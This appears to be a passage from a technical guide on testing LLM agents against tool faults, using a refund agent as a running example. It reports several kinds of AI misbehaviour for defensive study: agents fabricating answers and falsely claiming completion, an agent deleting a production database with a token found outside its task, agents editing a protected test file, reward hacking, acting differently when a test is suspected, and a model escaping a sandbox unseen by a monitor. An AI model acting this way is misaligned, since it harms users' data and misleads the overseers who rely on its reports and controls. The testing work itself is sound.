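Kaynar and colleagues also tested a monitor that runs a grounding check on final answers and recalculates totals, averages and counts from the rows the agent received. If the answer fails, the agent can revise it once. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, watches the run after any error and suggests what to do next.

| Version | Correct | Fabrication | Fabrication on truncated data |
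|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 45.6% | 17.3% | 38.3% |
| Honesty prompt | 44.9% | 13.7% | 40% |
| No written reasoning | 45.5% | 25.6% | 52% |
| Code checks, without the drift check | 54.7% | 13.4% | 40.7% |
| Full monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 32.1% |

The monitor did better overall than the honesty prompt, but it still missed most fabrications based on truncated data. An answer calculated correctly from half the rows is consistent with all the data the agent received. In 224 of 324 such runs, the monitor never acted because no error had appeared. The monitor can also reject good work. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less with the monitor, but its share of correct answers fell by 5.7 points.

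The software needs independent evidence to catch a plausible wrong result. Dip and colleagues get this evidence from extra queries whose results must add up. Suppose a shop has 200 orders from October, and 30 arrived damaged. The counts of damaged and undamaged orders should add up to 200. If the service ignores the damage condition, it returns 200 for both, and the total of 400 reveals the fault.

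They then compared what happened when the agent ran this check itself, when the scaffold ran it and added a warning, and when the scaffold withheld a count that had failed.

| | Wrong with silent faults: Sol | Terra | Luna | Correct with no fault: Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% | 98.6% | 93.1% | 84.7% |
| Agent runs the check | 2.5% | 3.9% | 6.9% | 29.2% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
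| Warning | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% | 77.8% | 68.1% | 69.4% |
| Warning, and the agent may answer "unknown" | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% | 86.1% | 76.4% | 73.6% |
| Scaffold withholds the count | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% | 100.0% | 98.6% | 95.8% |

The warning was enough for Sol but not for the other two. When the models ran the check themselves, they gave few wrong answers, apparently because they refused most tasks, including those with no fault. A tester who measured only the faulted runs would have called this a success.

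Withholding the count worked best, but mostly by making agents admit failure instead of fabricating an answer. In the main test, on seven open-weight models, wrong answers fell from 74.0% to 1.7%, but correct answers under faults also fell, from 16.4% to 2.4%. On six new types of fault, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, because some of those faults kept the totals consistent.

Panthi and Abdelfattah's monitor is instead designed to help the agent recover. It learns rules from clean runs, such as "this price is always positive", and when a result breaks one, it adds a note naming the problem and the tools that could help. On ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, this raised completion from 10.9% to 28.1% across four DeepSeek and Qwen models. A warning without the list of tools had no measurable effect, and restoring the list added 11.4 points.

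The monitor can help only if a result breaks one of its rules. It detected about 46% of faults modelled on real incidents. With one model, it caught 25 of 30 faults that showed up in structured values, but only 6 of 27 hidden in plausible text. A useful rule for the refund agent would require every order record to contain an amount paid that equals the list price minus the discount. The truncated record for A173 would fail this rule, and the scaffold could withhold it and point the agent to the receipt tool.

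### Training on failures

A team can also train the model to recover. *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned four open-weight models on more than 50,000 traces containing tool failures and suitable responses. When the fine-tuned agent meets an error, it also looks up the most similar of about 55 stored failures and follows the matching advice. Recovery rates rose from 22–50% before fine-tuning to 80–96% with both fine-tuning and the lookup. With fine-tuning alone they were 49–81%, so both parts seem to help. For Gemma 3 12B, the share of failures in which the agent falsely claimed success fell from 71% to 17%.

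These gains may be overstated. GPT-5 wrote the recovery examples, simulated the tools and graded the results, so the models may partly have learned to give responses that GPT-5 grades highly. Nearly all the figures for unfamiliar errors are identical to the main results, so they add little evidence that the training generalizes.

The lookup starts only when the software detects an error, so it doesn't help with a record that looks normal but lacks the amount paid. Yang and colleagues tried several training methods against plausible but false results and found only limited gains.

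## Checking what recovery did to outside systems

Suppose the refund agent requests a $40 refund for order A173 and the call times out. The payment service may never have carried out the request, or it may have sent the money but the reply was lost. It may also still be working on the request and send the money a minute later. The agent gets the same error message in all three cases.

The table shows how many refunds the customer ends up with, depending on what the agent does next. It assumes the payment service would accept a second refund for the same order.

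| Agent's next step | Request never carried out | Refund sent, reply lost | Request still in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the refund again | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Sends it again with the same request key as before | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Asks the payment service, and sends it again if no refund exists | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Assumes that it worked | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Some services block duplicate refunds themselves. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Jiapeng Li, 2026) introduces LIMBO, a benchmark whose simulated billing service returns an error if an agent tries to refund a whole charge twice. The agent has to recognize that this error means the customer already has the money.

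### Request keys, logs and reconciliation

An operation is idempotent if it has the same effect whether it is sent once or several times. Setting an order's status to "refunded" is idempotent, but adding $40 to a customer's store credit is not. A request key makes it safe to retry an operation that isn't idempotent. The scaffold attaches a key such as "case-881-refund" to the call, and the service carries out the request for each key at most once, returning the first result if the key arrives again. LIMBO's billing service, which follows the rules of the payment company Stripe, also rejects a request that reuses a key with different details, so a retry can't change the amount from $40 to $400.

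The key has to stay the same on every attempt, and the service has to remember it. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, assume that a service keeps keys for 24 hours, after which the key no longer makes a retry safe. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time period. This key changes if the retry falls in the next period, and it would make two genuine, identical refunds in the same period count as one. A key based on the shop's case number avoids both problems if each case has only one refund.

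A durable log helps after a crash. The scaffold writes to disk that it is about to send the refund, sends it, and then records the result. *Agent libOS* (2026) distinguishes three cases when the software restarts. If the log has no entry, nothing was sent. If the entry shows that sending had not begun, the software can cancel the action. If sending may have begun, the outcome is unknown, and a crash or timeout is not evidence that the refund didn't happen.

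Reconciliation means checking the outside system after an interruption to see whether the action took place. For the refund agent, the scaffold could look up the request key or list the refunds for A173. An empty list doesn't rule out a refund if the first request may still be in progress. *KedgeFlow* (2026) therefore recommends allowing for late effects before sending a new request or trying to undo the old one.

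### Reading the outside record

A test has to count refunds in the payment service's own record, because the agent's report often omits the duplicates. In LIMBO's main experiment, 1,279 runs produced at least one duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of those runs, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain.

Correct output is also poor evidence of what recovery did to outside systems. *Nexus* (2026) describes a test that crashed an agent's process just after an outside service had completed the third of six steps. All 24 runs, across four recovery set-ups, eventually produced the correct output, but six runs without a log repeated 18 steps in total.

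The final state of a database can also hide duplicates. If the agent charges a card twice and then reverses one charge, the balance is right, but the customer's account may have been overdrawn in between. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) reports that other researchers found τ²-bench's scoring program accepting a duplicated refund. The test should therefore count each operation. It should also wait for every pending request to finish before reading the record, or it will miss refunds that arrive late.

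An agent can leave a correct record by luck. For example, if it retries a refund without a key, there will still be exactly one refund if the first request happened to fail. Liu and colleagues therefore scored each decision against every situation that fitted what the agent had seen. They accepted a retry only if a valid key protected it, or if reliable evidence showed that the first attempt had ended without an effect and couldn't have one later.

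Small changes in wording affected this decision for one of the three models tested this way. GPT-5.6 Luna always had the valid key but sometimes also saw an invalid one. It retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 cases when the prompt labelled the invalid key "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time.

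### How recent models handle timeouts

LIMBO tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which are fairly close to the best models of December 2026. Its tasks included charging customers, sending email and deploying software, and each ended with an instruction to do everything exactly once. When a request had gone through and only the reply was lost, the six stronger models duplicated it in 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked first. When the request was still in progress, the same models duplicated it in 56% of runs. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate, at 25%.

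Li proved that checking alone can't rule out duplicates. Suppose an agent always finishes the task within ten minutes when its first request is lost, which it can do only by sending the request again. If the first request is instead delayed for an hour, every check in those ten minutes finds nothing, just as if it had been lost, so the agent sends the request again. The delayed request then creates a duplicate when it arrives.

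Waiting works if the service guarantees a short maximum delay. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds and a two-minute wait before checking, 99% of runs produced the right effects exactly once. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, only 84% did, even with a one-hour wait. With keys that the scaffold attached automatically, the figure was 94%, and runs took about a minute and a half on average.

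Few tools accept keys in LIMBO's standard version. The table shows how often four models (GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash) duplicated an action in that version and when every tool that needed keys accepted them.

| What happened to the first request | Few tools accept keys | All tools that need keys accept them |
|---|---|---|
| It went through, but the reply was lost | 9% | 4% |
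| It went through, but the server reported an error | 21% | 6% |
| It was still in progress | 61% | 9% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 7% |

Most of the remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key. Agents retried delayed requests with the original key 432 times, and none of these retries produced a duplicate.

When the scaffold automatically retried calls after timeouts and server errors, the share of runs with exactly the right effects fell from 72% to 50%. A team should therefore run timeout tests with its production retry settings and cover all three versions of the fault: a lost request, a lost reply and a delayed request.

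### Preventing duplicates and knowing the outcome

In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested the software that carries out an agent's actions. To keep the models' choices fixed, Xu replayed the same 96 saved responses from two models to 24 invented cases in every set-up. The models had proposed adding an alert, creating or updating a ticket, or changing a case's status if it was still the expected one.

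Xu injected ten classes of fault: an invalid permission, a crash at one of three points (after the software reserved the action, just before the action took effect, and just after), a lost or delayed reply, a failure to save evidence, a failure to record completion, a pause or forced stop, a repeated request, and tampering with the evidence. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux, using the outside system's own record to count the effects.

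The full setup combined permission checks, a durable log, fixed request keys that the outside system recognized, reconciliation and tamper-evident records. The counts below were the same on both platforms. The totals differ because each comparison covered different faults.

| Set-up | Effects repeated | Outcome still uncertain after a crash that followed the effect | Effects with no final entry in the action log |
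|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three simpler set-ups | 117 of 200 | 34 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Full set-up | 0 of 200 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Full set-up without reconciliation | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Full set-up without the action log | 0 of 300 | 0 of 100 | 170 of 170 |

Without reconciliation, the software never repeated an action, but after each of these crashes it could not determine whether the action had happened. In the shop, the customer would receive only one refund, but the case would stay open and nobody could tell them whether the money had gone out. This set-up would pass a test that counts only duplicate actions.

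The figure of 117 repeats depends on the mix of actions, so it doesn't estimate how often duplicates occur in live use. In a follow-up test with lost and delayed replies, the simpler set-ups repeated every alert and ticket update but no status change. The second request to change a status failed because the case no longer had the expected status. The shop could get similar protection if its refund tool accepted only orders whose status is still "paid" and changed that status in the same step.

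The zeros show that the mechanisms worked as designed on one machine, with a runtime and an outside system that Xu controlled. This result doesn't establish how they would perform with a real payment provider, which might discard keys or return old data when queried.

The full set-up was also slow. On Linux it handled 42 actions a second, compared with 319 for the simplest set-up, and on Windows it handled 3, compared with about 21. A shop that issues a few refunds a minute would hardly notice. Another drawback could matter more: the software did not mark an action as complete until it had saved the evidence, so when Xu made saving fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved.

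### Eight ways to leave outside systems inconsistent

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes eight patterns, including duplicates and missing effects. The refund examples below are adaptations.

| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | The agent retries after a timeout, and the customer receives $40 twice |
| Missing effect | The agent closes the case after a timeout, but no refund exists |
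| Orphaned compensation | The agent "reverses" an uncertain refund by charging the customer $40, although the refund never happened |
| Residue | The agent cancels a return, but the courier's collection stays booked |
| Premature effect | The agent emails "refund approved" before the manager decides, and the manager refuses |
| Contaminated result | One part of the agent emails a return number that another part created and then cancels |
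| Conflicting effects | Two agents read the same store-credit balance, and each writes a new total without the other's change |
| Phantom consequence | The agent cancels a replacement order after the supplier has already bought the parts |

The first three come from acting while the outcome is unknown, so a timeout test should have an assertion for each. The others need tests that cancel a task halfway or have two agents work on the same record.

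Testers can rarely learn from a tool's description which of these problems the tool prevents. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a provider label a tool as idempotent, but it has no standard label for a request key or a way to check an action's status. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools, 45% of which came from one publisher. Nearly half of the rest had no labels. Sending the same call twice in a test environment and counting the effects is safer than relying on the description.

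### Harm without an injected fault

Agents also damage outside systems while recovering from their own mistakes. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov studied recorded runs from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write short programs to control simulated apps. When a program fails halfway, the agent rewrites it and tries again, but the failed program may already have placed an order or changed a shopping cart.

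The outside record confirmed a half-finished change in 145 of 200 sampled cases. In 30 of the 143 cases with a clear outcome, the recovery did harm that remained at the end of the run. Adjusted for how the sample was chosen, the rate of such harm was about 25%, with a 95% interval of 16% to 34%. Most of the runs used older models such as GPT-4o, and nearly all the confirmed cases came from one shopping app, so the rate may be quite different for current agents and other tools.

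A third of the harmful recoveries were not duplicates. For example, the agent emptied a cart that the user had filled earlier or ordered the wrong product. A rule that flagged repeated calls found 75% of the duplicates but only 41% of all the harm in the sample.

Request keys wouldn't have prevented all the harmful actions either. If the scaffold had built each key from the call's content, the keys would have matched every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 cases. In 30 runs, they would also have matched actions the task required, such as putting a product back in the cart after emptying it. The test therefore has to compare every change with what the user asked for.

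### When a workaround exceeds the agent's authority

An agent can also recover by removing the obstacle. Kaynar and colleagues tested this on 24 tasks in which the operating system refused access to a file. When they let agents change the file's permissions, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. Llama 3.1 8B's share rose only from 0% to 4.2%, so being allowed to change permissions helped only an agent that could work out how to use that ability.

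In that sandbox, changing the file's permissions was a repair because the researchers had locked the file to create a fault, the task needed its contents, and they had allowed the change. The same command would be a breach if an administrator had locked the file to keep the agent out. The operating system might accept the command in both cases, so a successful command doesn't show that the agent was authorized to run it.

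Suppose the payment service replies that the refund agent's account may not issue refunds. The agent could respond in several ways:

| Agent's response | Customer receives $40 | Within its authority |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the case to a human | later, if approved | yes |
| Asks a manager through the shop's approval tool, gets permission and refunds $40 | yes | yes |
| Finds an administrator's key in a settings file and refunds $40 | yes | no |
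| Gives its own account refund rights, refunds $40 and removes the rights again | yes | no |

The last three leave the same refund in the payment service. To tell them apart, the tester has to write down before the run which changes the agent may make. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this with a benchmark of email, calendar and ticket tasks. Its software extracts every successful change from the trace, recording the tool, the action, the object, the fields changed and whether the change reaches anyone outside the organization. It then computes:

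unauthorized changes = changes made − changes permitted

The assertion passes only if nothing remains. The software scores the user's goal separately, so an agent can reach the goal and still fail the assertion. Across 11 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 12.8% of the runs that met the goal also contained an unauthorized change. That figure includes ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question and any change counted as a violation. On clear requests, the figure was 4.1%.

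For the refund agent, each permitted change should also specify the account or key the agent may use. The test should count refused attempts and changes the agent later undoes. In *The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026), agents had to repair software but couldn't pass every test without editing a protected test file. In the main single-agent runs, they edited it only after receiving a forged message giving them permission. One agent restored the file on its next turn, so a check of the final files alone would have missed the edit.

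### A production database deleted during a workaround

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Jer Crane gives a first-hand account of such a breach at PocketOS, the car rental software company he founded. On April 24, 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. It hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider.

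The agent found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete storage. A single call, with no confirmation step, deleted the production database and the backups stored on the same volume. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and its customers had to reconstruct recent bookings from payment records and emails. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*, the lost data was eventually recoverable.

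The account includes the agent's explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The agent wrote this afterwards, at Crane's request, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The token, the command and the missing confirmation are better evidence of how the damage became possible. Fortune (2025) reported an earlier, similar incident in which a Replit agent deleted a live company database in July 2025 during a freeze on changes.

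A team can turn the PocketOS incident into a test by giving the agent a credential that doesn't work, leaving a decoy token in an unrelated file and adding an assertion that fails if the agent uses the token. Even if the agent passes, the team should limit each real token to its purpose and keep backups where that token can't delete them. Crane's project already had rules against destructive actions, but they didn't stop the agent.

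### Keeping tests away from real systems

A test like this is dangerous if the decoy token works or the agent can reach the real database. Telling the agent in its prompt that the test is a simulation doesn't isolate it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

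For the refund agent, isolation requires at least the following:

- **A closed network.** A barrier outside the agent's control blocks every connection except those to the test services. The scaffold runs outside the barrier and contacts the model's provider itself.
- **Test credentials only.** The environment contains no key, saved login or customer record from the real shop, and the real services reject every credential in it.
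- **Substitute services.** Refunds go to a simulated payment service, and emails go to a test mailbox.
- **A fresh copy for each run.** Otherwise a delayed refund from one run can arrive in the next, or the agent can find files left by an earlier attempt.
- **Separate records.** The fault plan and the payment service's record stay where the agent can't read or change them.

Kaynar and colleagues' RetryRealistic uses a new directory for each run and permits only 24 shell commands. These include Python, which can normally open network connections, so restricting commands does not replace blocking the network.

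The team should test the isolation before starting the agent. A short script inside the environment can try to reach an outside website, the real payment service and the production database, and every attempt should fail. The team should repeat this check after each configuration change. The test software should also stop any run in which the agent tries to connect to an address outside the test environment.

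## What these tests cannot show

The refund agent could pass every test described so far and still fail in live use. The tests cover only some of the situations it will meet, and a test result doesn't always support the conclusion a team draws from it.

### Whether the agent ignored the evidence

Suppose issue_refund returns "completed" although no refund exists, and the agent tells the customer that the money is on its way. The agent trusted a false result over contrary evidence only if it had already seen such evidence, for example an empty list of refunds in the payment service.

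*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this condition holds. In one of its tests, a customer asks an airline agent to change a flight. The tool reports success, but the test software has blocked the change, so the reservation still shows the old flight. In one run, the agent tells the customer that the flight has changed and only then reads the reservation. In another, it reads the unchanged reservation first and still makes the same false claim. The agent disregarded evidence only in the second run, but a test that scores only the claim would score both runs the same.

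In the study, contrary evidence must come from a source at least as authoritative as the false result, concern the same reservation and request, and be unaffected by the fault. It must also be enough to contradict the false result, given what the agent can see. He and colleagues used a case only if an agent could get this evidence through ordinary tool calls before it needed the fact.

The tests used DeepSeek-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, all of which were weaker than the best models of December 2026. In 101 of 141 runs with a blocked flight change, the agent relied on the false report. The run totals in the table are calculated from the percentages given for each model.

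| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs | Relied on the false report |
|---|---|---|
| Before it used the report | 57 | 17 |
| Afterwards | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

Agents relied on the false report in 72% of all runs, but in only 30% of the runs where they had already seen contrary evidence. A claim that agents disregard evidence should use the 30% figure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro relied on the report in all 30 of its runs but never saw the unchanged reservation, so its result doesn't show how it handles a contradiction. The table also doesn't prove that seeing the record prevents the error, because models that re-read records may be more careful in other ways.

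Small details of the set-up can determine whether the agent sees the evidence. He and colleagues compared 115 pairs of runs, one in each pair with a cue to re-read the reservation and one without. With the cue, the agent re-read the reservation in 61 runs and saw the evidence in time in 54. Without it, the agent re-read the reservation in 18 runs and never saw the evidence in time. It relied on the false report in 76 runs with the cue and in all 115 without it.

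Another fault moved the date of a return flight to before the outbound flight. Agents relied on the impossible date in all 149 runs. These runs justify the stronger claim that agents can overlook evidence in front of them, because the same tool result showed both dates.

An agent can withdraw a false claim without fixing the booking. In 26 of the 27 runs where the agent saw the unchanged reservation too late, it had dropped the false claim by the end. The customer still has the old flight, though, unless the agent resends the change and the reservation then shows the new one. But in 14 of the 17 runs where the agent had seen the evidence in time and made the claim anyway, it still stood by the claim at the end. A test should therefore score separately whether the agent avoided the error, whether it later corrected itself, and whether the outside record is right.

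Automatic methods had trouble recovering these events from traces. A language model was given the trace, tool definitions and policy for each of 120 human-labelled runs. It identified reliance on the false result with an F1 score of 0.64 and found the exact step where reliance began in 34% of cases. When it was also given a definition of the fault, its F1 score rose to 0.82 and it found the exact step in 49% of cases. An adapted version of AgentRx did about as well, but it also flagged 16 of 30 runs in which the agent encountered the fault but did not rely on it.

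The study's own software, which works from a written definition of each false claim and the evidence that would refute it, did much better. Its labels matched people's in 111 of 120 cases for reliance and 66 of 70 for the timing of the evidence. A team can do the same by writing down, before the test, what evidence would reveal each silent fault, and then reporting results by when that evidence appeared.

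### Paths the tests never reach

An agent with three options at each of ten steps can take 3¹⁰, or 59,049, different paths, so 200 runs can cover at most about 0.3% of them. In practice the problem is smaller, because agents take some paths far more often than others and many differences between paths are harmless.

Repeated runs usually find the common paths but can miss rare ones. A path that the agent takes in 1% of runs has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in 200 runs, but one that it takes in 0.1% of runs will probably not appear. Teams can estimate the chance that the next run will take a new path with Good-Turing estimation, a standard statistical method. It is about the number of paths seen exactly once, divided by the number of runs. If 30 paths appeared only once in 200 runs, that chance is about 15%. The team can't tell from this estimate whether the unseen paths are dangerous,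 and it applies only to the kinds of request in the test.

Another approach is to test each choice at least once instead of testing every path. Ten steps with three options each contain only 30 choices, and three well-chosen runs could include them all. A tester can't dictate the model's choices but can steer them with different requests and tool results. Testing every choice still misses failures that need a particular combination, such as an agent that skips the policy and then handles an order with two earlier refunds.

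Bhardwaj proposes measuring the coverage of tools, paths, states, boundary cases and models. Tool coverage, the simplest of these, is the number of tools that the tests call divided by the number available. By itself it is little evidence of thorough testing, because a tool called once with trivial input counts as much as one called many times with varied input. A single correct run for order A173 calls all five of the refund agent's tools, so it gives full tool coverage without testing a refusal.

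For multi-agent systems, *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) counts the agents, permitted and forbidden tool connections, and handoffs that the tests have exercised. It argues that success on whole tasks is not a reliable sign of this coverage, because a system can finish its tasks without using some of its parts.

Existing tests leave many gaps even in the ordinary code around the model. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined branches in real scaffolds where the next step depends on something the model produced. Of 98 branches that control the order of the work, tests exercised every outcome for 14 and no outcome for 62. Coverage was better for branches that handle tool calls, where tests exercised every outcome for 63 of 165. Teams can close many of these gaps by passing made-up model outputs to the scaffold, without running a live model.

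Adding test cases brings diminishing returns. In *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026), expanding a set of generated safety tests from 10 cases to 100 kept revealing new kinds of unsafe tool use, but each addition revealed fewer. Nobody has settled how much testing is enough, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) lists trace coverage criteria as an open problem. For now, coverage measures are most useful for identifying what the team has not tested.

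### Faults that nobody thought to inject

A fault list contains only failures that someone thought of. No published study seems to have measured how well the usual injected faults match the failures that agents meet in production. Studies of real failures suggest that a list of tool errors leaves out several important kinds of failure.

Many failures start with the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The faults arose early, mostly from agents' decisions or invented statements about the state of the task. In most runs, the trace already contained evidence that should have stopped the work. In about a third of the runs, agents detected the problem but never removed its effects. AI tools helped label the traces, so the exact shares are less certain than the general pattern.

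Routine operations can also break an agent that is working correctly. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (2026) studies what happens when a hosting platform restarts, replaces or shuts down the program that runs an agent, which can, for example, erase what the agent had stored about an unfinished refund. Simulated crashes cover only part of this. Xu notes that stopping a process or injecting a read or write error is not equivalent to a power cut or failing hardware.

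The most serious reported failures often involve actions that change something. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) searched 16,586 problem reports about coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures. It rated nearly 60% of them high or critical in severity, and 170 involved data loss. Unauthorized changes and misleading claims of completion were frequent among the severe cases. People are more likely to report serious failures than minor ones, so the 60% doesn't describe failures in general. The findings still support prioritizing faults in tools that make changes.

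Tests that inject one fault at a time cannot show how an agent handles simultaneous faults. An agent that handles each fault correctly may have no good plan when both occur. The refund agent has 41 combinations of one tool and one fault, which make 820 possible pairs, and testing each pair 20 times would take 16,400 runs. A team can start with pairs that disable both a tool and its substitute, such as a truncated order record together with a timeout in the receipt tool.

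Faults that worsen slowly are just as hard to capture in a single run. If a payment service takes two seconds to respond in January and 28 seconds in March, every call still succeeds under a 30-second limit, but many will fail once response times pass that limit. A tester can increase the delay slightly with each run and record where the agent's behaviour changes. Evidence on how agents cope with either kind of fault appears to be lacking.

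The best way to find faults the tests miss is to learn from real incidents. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) reports on 22 silent failures in one production system and the 827 automatic checks that now protect it. A team can add a fault to its list after every incident, and can also use new incidents to check how complete the list is. If four of the last ten incidents had no counterpart among the injected faults, the list is missing a large part of what goes wrong.

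### Results expire when the system changes

A test result applies only to the combination of model, scaffold, prompt and tools that was tested. In He and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra had the same scaffold, prompt and tools. Luna saw the unchanged reservation before using the false report in all 29 of its runs and relied on the report in one, while Terra saw the reservation in time in two of its 25 runs and relied on the report in all 25. A team that switched from Luna to Terra could unknowingly lose the protection that Luna's behavior had provided.

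A new version can also fail in ways that no existing test covers. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, for example, introduced "calculator hacking", a new form of reward hacking (scoring well in training without doing the task as intended). In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a method that would have revealed it before release. They take real conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. They then search the replies for known and unknown kinds of misbehaviour and estimate how common each kind will be.

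The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. But its estimates for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming nothing would change. The worst error was for calculator hacking, which was forecast to occur 1.7 times per 100,000 turns but actually occurred 35.2 times.

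Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and the real environment. Agents are exposed to this problem because their tools depend on outside systems. To run last month's requests through a new version of its agent, the shop would need a simulated payment service that holds the right orders and refunds. This test would still show how the new version would behave better than old pass rates do, and it would include requests that the test writers had not imagined.

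### Agents that suspect a test

Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 summarizes the results in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that an evaluator was reading its reasoning.

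A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily act differently. In its system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reports signs that awareness of a test shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card gives little indication of how large the effect was or whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

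Two experiments suggest that the effect depends on the model and on what the test appears to measure. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task that gave models an incentive to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely changed the rate for Fable 5.1, from 57% to 53%. The author calls this quick experiment very tentative, and it covers only one task.

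*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. The tests put warnings, restrictions or obstacles in the agent's way. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, so suspecting a test does not always make agents look better than they are. Telling the agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose shifted its success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was wrong.

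This is the closest evidence for tool faults, because a refused permission is one such obstacle. No published study seems to have examined whether agents respond differently to injected tool failures when they suspect a test. Suspicion could plausibly make them more careful or less. An agent that takes a timeout for a test of caution might check the payment service more carefully than usual, while one that believes the money is imaginary might resend the refund without checking.

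Testers can measure how suspecting a test affects an agent's behaviour by running the same fault with and without a sentence that explains the fault's purpose. They can also remove obvious clues, such as a customer called "Test User" or an order number that appears in every run. Realistic requests help too, and Williams and colleagues found that models suspected a test about as often in simulated deployments as in real traffic. A bad result should still count when the agent believed nothing was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give this advice in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, after finding that Mythos 5 often reached that belief through invalid reasoning.

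### Rare failures at scale

Suppose a large company's agent handles 100,000 tasks a day. The upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate after n clean runs then leaves room for many failures:

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be | Possible failures per day |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

The true numbers may be much lower than these upper limits. But to be 95% confident of at most one failure a day, the company would need to run three days' worth of tasks, all representative of real requests, without a failure. Simulated deployments have a similar limit. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new misbehaviour at about three cases per 100,000 turns.

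Since testing can't rule out rare failures, the company also needs to detect them in use and limit the damage. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring as a way to detect mistakes and unauthorized actions, then trigger automatic safeguards or human review. For refunds, a simple monitor could compare every payment with the order record and hold any mismatch before the money moves. However, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that a hazard may persist even after it is detected if nobody who receives the alert can intervene.

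At this volume, a judge that wrongly flags only 0.5% of good runs would raise about 500 false alarms a day. Filters that use little compute can reduce the work but may miss cases. When Anthropic looked for cybersecurity tests in which Claude had reached the internet, its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and overlooked the set that contained a fourth incident. A later scan started with about 481 million transcripts. Software searched them for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

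Agents may also evade a monitor. In UK AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技. The monitor had access only to the agent's actions. The researchers had also told the model to escape, and the model refused in 64% of runs, so the result doesn't predict how often an ordinary agent would hide something. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning.

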